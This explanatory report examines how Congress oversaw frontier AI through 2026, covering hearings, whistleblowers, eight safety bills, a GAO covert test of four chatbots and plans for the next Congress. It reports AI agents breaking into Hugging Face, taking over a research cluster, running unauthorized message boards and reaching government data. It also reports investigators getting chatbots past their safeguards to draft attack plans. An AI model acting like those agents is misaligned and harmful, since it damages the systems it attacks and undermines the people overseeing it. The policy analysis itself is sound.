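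Grassley's bill could have made the fired OpenAI employee's case easier to resolve. It covers concerns raised inside a company, so she would not have needed to contact Congress. If her warnings met the standard of a substantial and specific danger, and she could show that they contributed to her dismissal, OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have fired her anyway. SB 53 would probably not have helped, because her reported concerns were about a product harming children rather than a catastrophe.

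### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. When he left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote on X that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quoted his warning that AI could "kill us all in a decade."

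His resignation attracted far more attention than most hearings. Blackburn (2026), in *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms*, called his message alarming but "far from surprising" and said it was past time for Congress to act. She also promoted several of her own bills, including one on children's online safety and another on unauthorized digital copies of people's voices. Within a week, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Johnson said Congress should not rush AI legislation.

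The senators mostly returned to proposals they already had, so Coxon seems to have added urgency more than new ideas. His influence is also hard to isolate because Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown that week and Congress was still reacting to the Hugging Face break-in.

Coxon's public statement was mainly a forecast and a judgment about the companies' conduct. Meeting notes, test results or the names of people who had overruled a warning would be more useful to investigators, but whistleblower law gave him little reason to supply them. He built models, so he may not have counted as safety staff under SB 53. Grassley's bill would have protected him if he had taken specific evidence to a senator, but not for his posts on X.

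Later that month, The New York Times reported, in an article cited by Lau and colleagues, that employees had warned OpenAI's executives about poor supervision of model tests. The executives reportedly dismissed the warnings because they did not want to delay releases. This was much closer to what Hawley was trying to establish about OpenAI. If employees gave the newspaper this information, Grassley's bill would not have protected them either, but it would have protected them if they had told Hawley.

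The Federal Trade Commission was in a better position to follow up. In October, it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent AI security incidents while investigating possible consumer protection violations, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The commission could use those documents to check an insider's account against the company's records. But it enforces consumer protection law, which may not cover a dangerous experiment inside a laboratory. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was also due to become a vice chair of the president's new AI task force, while the White House preferred to let the companies police themselves.

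## Did the hearings lead to legislation on frontier AI?

As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed any law requiring frontier AI developers to test their models, report dangerous incidents or keep the ability to shut a model down, though members had proposed all three. Each of the eight main bills had at least one sponsor who had already questioned AI witnesses at a hearing or written to OpenAI. But members unveiled or tried to pass seven of the eight in the three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and some of the ideas predated both the break-in and the hearings.

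| Bill | Sponsors and date | What it would do | Earlier hearing or letter | Furthest step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal, September 29, 2025 | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI | Both led the September 2024 hearing | Referred to Senate Commerce |
| Secure AI Development Act | Warner, July 21, 2026 | Require secure testing before release | Warner signed the July 2024 letter to OpenAI | Introduced |
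| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran, July 23, 2026 | Require developers to be able to shut models down | Moran spoke at the June 2025 hearing | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan, July 23, 2026 | Require safety plans, incident reports and outside audits | Trahan co-wrote the August 2024 letter | Referred to House Energy and Commerce |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy, by September 2026 | Require a kill switch in advanced models | Kennedy spoke at the September 2024 hearing | Blocked by Paul, September 16 |
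| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Warner, Schatz and Kim, by September 2026 | Create an AI safety board | Warner and Schatz signed the July 2024 letter | Blocked by Cruz, September 29 |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Sanders and Casar, September 23, 2026 | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development | Casar wrote to OpenAI about the break-in | Unveiled |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley and Murphy, October 2026 | Make companies and users liable for hacking by AI agents | Hawley promoted it at the September 2026 hearing | Introduced |

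The penalties vary widely. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that break the Hawley–Blumenthal rules. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, Warner's bill would fine developers at least $100,000 a day if they don't give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release. At the minimum rate, a company that ignored Warner's rule for a year would owe $36.5 million, which a large developer might accept as a cost of doing business.

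### Hawley's liability bill

The AI Agent Accountability Act is the bill most closely tied to a hearing. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told Hawley's subcommittee on September 30 that Congress should amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover attacks by AI agents. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the bill the following week. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that it would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage.

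Hawley had outlined the bill in a Washington Post op-ed on September 29, the day before Ohm testified, so its similarity to Ohm's suggestion doesn't show that Hawley got the idea from him. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley's plan already extended federal hacking law to AI companies. He may have invited Ohm because they agreed. The bill as announced also leaves out Ohm's more ambitious request, strict liability for the worst cases.

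The bill's knowledge requirement may have changed after the hearing. Hawley first described a plan that would let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and had failed to create reasonable safeguards. The announced bill also covers a company that "had reason to know," so a developer could not escape liability simply by avoiding tests that might reveal a problem. Ohm or Murphy may have suggested the wording, or Hawley's first summary may have been imprecise. At most, the hearing helped Hawley refine a bill he had already decided to introduce.

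### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill about a year after they heard from the former insiders. Saunders, Toner and Mitchell had all asked for independent testing, while only Harris had asked Congress to license developers. The senators' earlier framework had included licenses, but the new bill centered on testing, so the witnesses may have influenced them.

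But the framework had also included an independent oversight body, so the senators already wanted outside scrutiny of AI before the insiders testified. The bill also relies on a government department, whereas the witnesses had emphasized third-party auditors. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) lists national security, civil liberties and labor protections as the program's concerns, but labor was not a major subject of the 2024 hearing.

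When the two senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, they cited newer evidence. In a letter quoted by Solender, they wrote that recent attacks by swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger and that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and does not appear to have moved since. Hawley and Blumenthal had heard the insiders testify in a Judiciary subcommittee, but Cruz chaired Commerce, and at that committee's best-known AI hearing, executives had asked for fewer obstacles. Other warnings also went to committees with little control over the bills. Beall described a race that humanity might lose to the House committee on China, but such select committees can't send bills to the floor. The FRONTIER Act went to House Energy and Commerce, whose oversight subcommittee had examined chatbots.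 Members persuaded by a hearing therefore still had to persuade colleagues who had not been there.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan released on June 4, 2026, more than a month before the break-in. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) shows that the draft already required developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and undergo independent audits. The break-in therefore can't explain the core of the bill, though it may have drawn more attention to it.

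The sponsors split the draft into separate bills to avoid sending one bill to as many as eight committees. The House Science Committee approved 11 of these in July, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Those 11 bills contained most of the package, but the safety rules for the most powerful systems were in the FRONTIER Act, which that committee did not handle.

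Parts of the FRONTIER Act resemble ideas Congress heard in 2024. Toner had proposed licensing auditors instead of developers, and the bill would let a new under secretary of commerce license independent organizations to assess AI companies. Trahan and Warren had asked OpenAI whether a government institute could delay or halt a release. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk," WLRN reported.

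State laws are a more direct source for the bill. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal requirements. California already required its largest developers to publish safety frameworks, and in September 2026 it also adopted a system for certifying independent evaluators. Obernolte, a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, probably knew the subject before any hearing.

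In November, Trahan was rewriting the bill to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report summarized by Lau and colleagues. These changes are the clearest match with testimony, since Kokotajlo had asked senators on September 30 for much more transparency and had focused on the same danger. But Trahan was not on the subcommittee that heard him, and Coxon had given the public a similar warning when he resigned three weeks before the hearing. The testimony and the publicity around Coxon could each have contributed.

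Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a December floor vote on a combined package. Neither appears to have happened by early December, and he had not signed on to Trahan's changes.

### What the break-in explains

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI acknowledged its role on July 21, the same day Warner introduced his Secure AI Development Act (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The bill was one of six he introduced that day, so he had evidently been preparing them before OpenAI's announcement.

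Warner gave other reasons for acting in a speech published as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). He said that Congress had waited too long to set rules for social media, and that the worst failures of the intelligence agencies, which he had overseen for years, often came when officials recognized a threat but did not act until after a crisis. He did not mention any AI hearing. In 2024, he and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, had already proposed better tracking of AI security and safety incidents.

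The 2024 letter to OpenAI seems more likely to have influenced Warner than any hearing did. The letter asked about early government access to OpenAI's next model, and Warner's bill would make such access compulsory. But the bill would leave incident reporting voluntary, on the model of the aviation industry (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). Voluntary reporting would do little to address Senator Kim's concern that companies might never disclose many incidents.

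The break-in was a more direct cause of the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement. The Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a power for the Homeland Security Department to order emergency action against dangerous systems. At the June 2025 hearing, Moran had worried about automated AI research but concluded that America had to win the race. Thirteen months later, he was asking Congress to ensure that people could stop the most powerful systems. His interest predated the break-in, which probably explains the bill's timing better than the hearing does.

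Similarly, Senator Kennedy was skeptical of licensing AI developers in 2024, but by September 2026 he wanted a law requiring a kill switch and warned about recursive self-improvement. His bill would have left the companies in charge of using the switch, so he had not necessarily become more favorable to a powerful regulator. Paul objected on the Senate floor, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause further delay, A News reported.

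Cruz's change of position is the best evidence that events outside the hearings mattered. At his May 2025 hearing, he invited Altman to criticize government approval of AI. By September 2026, he was working with Klobuchar and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, on a bill about catastrophic risks. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The hearing had pointed in the opposite direction, so it can't explain why Cruz was negotiating such a bill.

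Even this does not prove that the break-in changed Cruz's mind. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, which he had tried to restrict in 2025, so he may have accepted federal safety rules in exchange for limiting the states.

The negotiations produced no bill that both parties would support. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the talks' strongest supporter, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz blocked Warner's safety board bill the same day, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Lau and colleagues counted two blocked AI safety bills that month, which were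 probably the ones that Paul and Cruz stopped, not Grassley's whistleblower bill.

### The 99–1 vote on state AI laws

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. The House committee on China had discussed loss of control over AI at a hearing six days earlier, but the timing alone doesn't show that the hearing influenced the vote.

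The senators' reasons suggest otherwise. The House had approved a ten-year moratorium in May. Cruz's version in the Senate would have tied certain federal broadband money to a state's compliance. Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with him, then withdrew her support and offered the amendment to remove the provision. She said even the compromise could let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. Her state, Tennessee, had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

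State officials had also lobbied against the moratorium. Forty attorneys general opposed it in May, and in the week of the hearing 17 Republican governors asked Congress to remove it. They were defending their states' existing laws and power to pass more. No senator appears to have attributed their vote to the hearing or to fear of losing control of AI.

Opposition to a moratorium was also weaker than the vote suggests. After the compromise collapsed, Cruz and nearly every other supporter voted to remove the provision, and only Tillis voted to keep it.

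In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that aimed to stop states from regulating AI. Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (2026) describes a bill by six Democratic senators to cancel the order so that states would not lose federal funds for passing AI safeguards. The White House renewed its call for preemption in March 2026, arguing that conflicting state laws would hurt American innovation. The disagreement over preemption then complicated the FRONTIER Act, whose original version would have imposed a three-year preemption of state rules on how companies build models.

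### What the companies wanted

AI companies influenced the legislation more directly than most witnesses could in five minutes of testimony. Semafor reported that AI laboratories and advocacy groups were giving congressional staff comments on the Senate draft before the public could read it. Commenting on the draft allowed them to request specific wording.

In October, Anthropic went further and circulated its own draft bill among a few congressional offices. According to Lau and colleagues, the bill would require registered outside evaluators to report imminent risks within 72 hours. The Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model, but only if a disaster was predictable and imminent and would kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses. The cause would also have to be a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

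The draft would also have preempted some state laws, including California's SB 53. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and one argued that it could make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. Anthropic said it would revise the preemption language and reconsider the risk thresholds.

The Business Times reported that on November 30, Amodei asked Congress for further measures: mandatory risk assessments, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, and government authority to halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. The waiting period would address the danger Kokotajlo had described to senators.

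The September hearing was not responsible for all of this. Amodei had called for embedded evaluators on September 12, before Hobbhahn told senators in his testimony to require them. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to seek national rules, which could replace a growing number of state laws and bind its competitors. Those reasons don't make the proposals bad, but they could also explain why the proposals reached Congress.

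The November election gave members another reason to act. Lau and colleagues reported that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their choice of candidates. The question combined two issues, so the result also included voters who were worried about a data center's electricity use but had no opinion on superintelligence. Still, the election probably improved the prospects for AI legislation more than any hearing did, because it replaced many of the members who would vote on the bills.

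### Who influenced whom?

Evidence beyond timing also suggests that the hearings influenced later bills. Hawley, Blumenthal, Moran and Kennedy all heard testimony about advanced AI before they sponsored bills on it. Witnesses had already suggested independent tests, licensed auditors and greater liability, so sponsors had a public record to draw on when the break-in made the subject urgent. Without the hearings, some members might still have been learning the basics of AI agents in the summer of 2026.

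A skeptic would argue that members who already care about AI both attend hearings and write bills. Hawley chose the subject and witnesses of the September 2026 hearing after deciding what legislation he wanted. Sanders and Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence on September 3, before Hinton briefed senators. Supporters of legislation usually cited events rather than hearings when they argued for urgency. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, cited the Hugging Face break-in when they announced a bill on tracking and controlling AI agents. A coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts.

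The skeptic better explains when the bills appeared. Warner similarly said in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment." But after a crisis, lawmakers still have to decide whether to license auditors, test models or create a right to sue. The hearings and letters probably helped with those choices, though state laws and company drafts did too.

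None of the eight bills appears to have had its own legislative hearing. Such a hearing would have let witnesses comment on the bill's text, and comparing the text before and after the hearing would have shown whether their advice mattered.

### What had become law

Congress passed some narrower AI legislation. In May 2025, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which he signed that December, required the Pentagon to create a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. Neither law required developers to test their frontier models or report incidents.

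The next defense bill was still under negotiation in early December 2026. The House version, which passed 216–212 in July, would create a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with whistleblower protections, and direct the Pentagon to preserve human responsibility for AI-driven uses of force. Both provisions concern the military's own use of AI, so neither would inform the public about what happens inside commercial laboratories.

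The chip export restrictions had a better chance of reaching the final text, since Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding some. Lawmakers were already circulating revised language in November, before Huang testified, so his hearings could not have inspired the proposals, though the hearings might have won them some votes. The restrictions would limit what Chinese developers can buy but would not require government testing of new American models before release.

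## What could make oversight by the new Congress more informative?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. They will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. When the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, they will take over the committee chairs and gain the power to subpoena AI companies. They could then demand records that OpenAI did not volunteer in 2024 or 2026. The president could still veto any new law for developers.

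### What the incoming chairs have promised

On election day, Senator Ed Markey wrote that Democrats would "need to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing." He was replying to someone who had suggested "televised trials" of technology executives.

The tracker in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists more specific promises. The table adds a statement by Senator Maggie Hassan from MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) and one by Representative Zoe Lofgren from FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*.

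| Member | Position | Subject | In the member's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maggie Hassan | Incoming chair, Senate Homeland Security | AI risks to homeland security and infrastructure | "Congress must quickly take up and pass legislation to address AI safety threats" |
| Hakeem Jeffries | Expected speaker of the House | Nvidia and the Commerce Department | "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" |
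| Jim Himes | Senior Democrat, House Intelligence | How Nvidia's chips reached China | "pursuing these issues next year and beyond" |
| Delia Ramirez | Seeking to chair House Homeland Security's oversight subcommittee | The Homeland Security Department's technology contractors | "illegal and unconstitutional surveillance of the American people" |
| Zoe Lofgren | Expected chair, House Science | President Trump's changes to science agencies | "We're going to do oversight" |

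Only Hassan's inquiry is mainly about what AI models can do. The others deal with serious subjects, but Congress won't find out from them when OpenAI first learned that its agents were misbehaving. Hassan will be in a good position to find out, because she will lead the full committee that oversees the subcommittee investigating OpenAI under Hawley, and the full committee's current rules let its chair issue a subpoena alone. She does not appear to have said whether she will continue Hawley's investigation.

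### The covert tests of four chatbots

Hassan plans to hold one of her first hearings in response to a report she requested from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. In spring 2026, GAO investigators covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help someone plan an attack. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario with mass casualties and two to one with economic damage. GAO released the report on November 18 but withheld the prompts and did not disclose which chatbot gave which answers.

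Safeguards on all four chatbots interrupted the investigators, who still obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. After consulting experts, GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable despite some errors. It did not claim that a real attack would have succeeded.

GAO also wrote that the details the chatbots provided "were not novel" and that many were available online, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). It thought the chatbots mainly saved time, finishing in hours what could have taken weeks or months, but it did not measure this. Anthropic questioned whether the tests showed any advantage over an ordinary web search. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its work, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror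 Attacks* (2026). Hassan could ask for that comparison before her hearing, since it would show how much danger the chatbots add.

Anthropic said it took the finding seriously but could not verify it. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to establish statistical significance or rank the chatbots. Google said GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI said it had since strengthened Grok's safeguards. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. OpenAI also reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported more refusals. GAO did not independently verify that result.

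Companies can give Google's answer after almost any government test whose results take months to publish. A small repeat test on current models shortly before the hearing would make that answer less useful.

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reported that Kevin Walsh of GAO called the results evidence that the companies running these chatbots did not fully control them. That is a different problem from the loss of control that Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn had described to senators. GAO's investigators deliberately misused the chatbots, whereas nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

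Even so, GAO collected evidence for Congress without the companies' knowledge, and the companies did not select it. Hassan obtained it while in the minority, without a subpoena. The method works only for products GAO can access, so it can't reveal much about models that developers are still testing internally.

### A single committee on AI

From 2024 to 2026, witnesses often warned one committee while another controlled the relevant bill. For example, Hawley and Blumenthal heard the former insiders in a Judiciary subcommittee, but their testing bill went to Commerce. A select committee on AI could hear the evidence in one place and follow it up over two years.

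Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee on AI in November, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) argues that a joint committee of both chambers is the best chance for action on automated AI research.

The main opposition comes from people who would lose influence. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, met the same resistance when he sought a House select committee in February 2025. He said the existing committees felt "like we want to steal their jurisdiction away", according to Axios' *What we're hearing* (2025). Cruz said taking AI away from his committee and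 others "makes no sense." Wyden, the incoming chair of Senate Finance, wanted to "see the specifics." Van Hollen supported a joint committee but lost the Senate Democratic leadership race to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

The chairs also have a reasonable argument. Their committees can send bills to the floor and already have staff who know the subject, while a select committee may only be able to make recommendations. Congress has tried special AI panels before. Schumer's bipartisan working group recommended in 2024 that the country spend at least $32 billion on AI over three years. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that past working groups and committees had failed to advance bills beyond basic proposals and road maps.

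A small panel could also be easier for the industry to influence. In December 2025, Jeffries created a House Democratic commission on AI, with Lofgren among its leaders (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Leader Jeffries announces new House Democratic commission AI and innovation*, 2025). Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* reported that the commission's five leaders had received outsized support from political groups, executives and investors linked to AI. The donations do not show that any of the leaders changed a position, but they are a good reason to ask who would choose the members of a select committee.

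A select committee seems worthwhile only if it can issue subpoenas and either approve bills itself or require the standing committees to consider its proposals by a deadline. Without those powers, it would repeat the warnings that existing committees already hear.

### Documents before testimony

Hawley held his September hearing before OpenAI's written answers were due and without a witness from the company. A committee could first demand the incident logs and internal warnings, then interview the engineers who handled them, and then call Altman. Members could then compare his answers with the records.

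Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, wanted a similar sequence in the Nvidia inquiry. He said members should question the FBI "upfront before we even bring in Jensen and the Nvidia folks." The new House majority will be able to compel testimony and documents, as King & Spalding's *Where do we go from here* noted before the election.

This approach is slow. A company can dispute the scope of a request or send thousands of technical pages that committee staff struggle to interpret, while it releases its next model. The committee might lose the attention that makes executives willing to cooperate. The committee could start with a few narrow requests, such as every message in which someone told an OpenAI manager about the agents' unauthorized message boards, and hold an early hearing with outside experts while it waits.

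### Unpublished tests and training plans

OpenAI's 2024 letter to senators contained assurances but no figure for the computing power it had used for safety. In *The Congress that could decide AI*, Wiblin, a podcast host who favors slowing the AI race, suggests questions that would be harder to answer with assurances alone. He wants Congress to ask company staff under oath which models they are training and how much computing power they are using. He also wants Congress to ask whether they have left safety tests unpublished because the results were embarrassing, and what happened when a swarm of agents took over an OpenAI research cluster. Sworn answers from current staff could also confirm or correct Kokotajlo's second-hand account of a serious compromise of OpenAI's internal infrastructure.

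An oath won't help much if the witness doesn't know the answer or claims not to remember it. A committee would therefore learn more by questioning the people who ran the tests as well as their chief executive.

Companies could fairly object that their training plans would be valuable to competitors and foreign spies. They might also respond by running fewer tests that could embarrass them, or by writing less down. In 2025, House members questioned Anthropic about a blackmail experiment it had published voluntarily, and a company that had published nothing similar would have faced easier questioning. Asking every large developer the same questions would reduce this penalty for openness, but stopping companies from avoiding tests altogether would require a legal duty to test.

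### Closed sessions

Some of these answers should remain secret, at least until developers have fixed the flaws involved. A committee can question an executive in private and still keep a transcript, as two House committees did with Huang.

But a closed session can postpone difficult questions. House Republicans dropped the Intelligence Committee from Huang's interviews, saying the committee would question him separately about classified matters. Its chairman, Rick Crawford, worried that classified information could come out in the unclassified sessions. According to IBTimes Australia's *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026), a Democratic spokesperson said Crawford had not yet formally requested the classified interview.

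Gregory Meeks said a transcribed interview "should not replace a public hearing." That seems right for AI developers too. A committee could question an executive privately about security details, publish an edited transcript by a fixed date, and then ask the questions about management decisions again at a public hearing. Voters would still have to trust the committee's judgment about what to remove from the transcript.

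### Mandatory incident reports

Better questioning would not help Congress with incidents it has never heard of. OpenAI took weeks to tell the Australian government that an agent had reached the government's own data.

Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could win large majorities in both chambers. A June 2026 House draft would have required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. An agency could investigate a report more thoroughly than a committee could. If Congress also received a copy, an administration that opposes regulation could not ignore the report unnoticed.

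A broad definition of an incident could make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones, while a narrow one could leave out an attack that stayed inside a company's own network. Sending reports to many congressional offices could leak a flaw before anyone fixes it. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the government to know more about automated AI research but warn against creating a regulatory system that is likely to be misused, such as one that concentrates power in a few companies.

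Reporting also depends on a company noticing the incident and telling the truth about it, so someone would need authority to inspect its logs. A permanent duty to report requires a law, but in the meantime committees can subpoena records of past incidents if they know what to ask for.

### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI on September 9, seven weeks after the company acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face break-in. A new House group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, is supposed to react faster. Its co-chairs are Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran, and it has more than two dozen members. Lau and colleagues report that after an AI failure or security breach, the caucus plans to use members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to assess the causes and advise Congress.

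The caucus could also help members learn the subject before a crisis. In September, House Speaker Johnson said Congress was "obviously less qualified" than AI developers to write the rules, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*.

However, a caucus cannot issue subpoenas or approve bills. If its information comes from friendly contacts at AI companies, those companies will again decide what Congress learns. Another caucus leader, Pramila Jayapal, hosted a hearing on AI in September while in the minority. News India Times' *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI* lists a former Meta employee and a bereaved mother among the witnesses, but nobody representing an AI developer. The new caucus will be most useful if it quickly passes what it learns to a committee that can compel answers.

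### The veto

None of these changes would give Democrats enough votes to override a veto, which takes 67 senators and 290 House members if every member votes. Based on the seats Democrats hold so far, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans, even if no Democrat defected. They would need only four Republican senators to end debate on a bill.

Trump recently wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. But he has also said he favors kill switches, so he might sign a narrow safety bill. Wiblin suggests attaching other measures to bills that are hard to veto, such as the annual defense bill. Senators could question nominees for AI-related posts and reject those who give unsatisfactory answers, though this would give them more influence over federal agencies than over the laboratories.

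Better evidence might persuade some Republicans. Wiblin guesses that a majority large enough to override a Trump veto would require another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. Frost, the senior Democrat on a House Oversight subcommittee, was pessimistic even about ordinary legislation. He told an April roundtable that he did not trust Congress to adopt sensible safeguards, according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).

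Committees can make oversight more informative by holding hearings on the text of particular bills and then voting on them, even if they expect a veto. Members would then have to say which rules they support, and Trump would have to decide whether to reject a specific safeguard. With a veto likely, members may be tempted to hold hearings instead of voting. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that a September memo from an AI program built by a Jeffries staffer recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill". Jeffries' office said he did not know about the program and never used its material, so the memo is not evidence of his plans.
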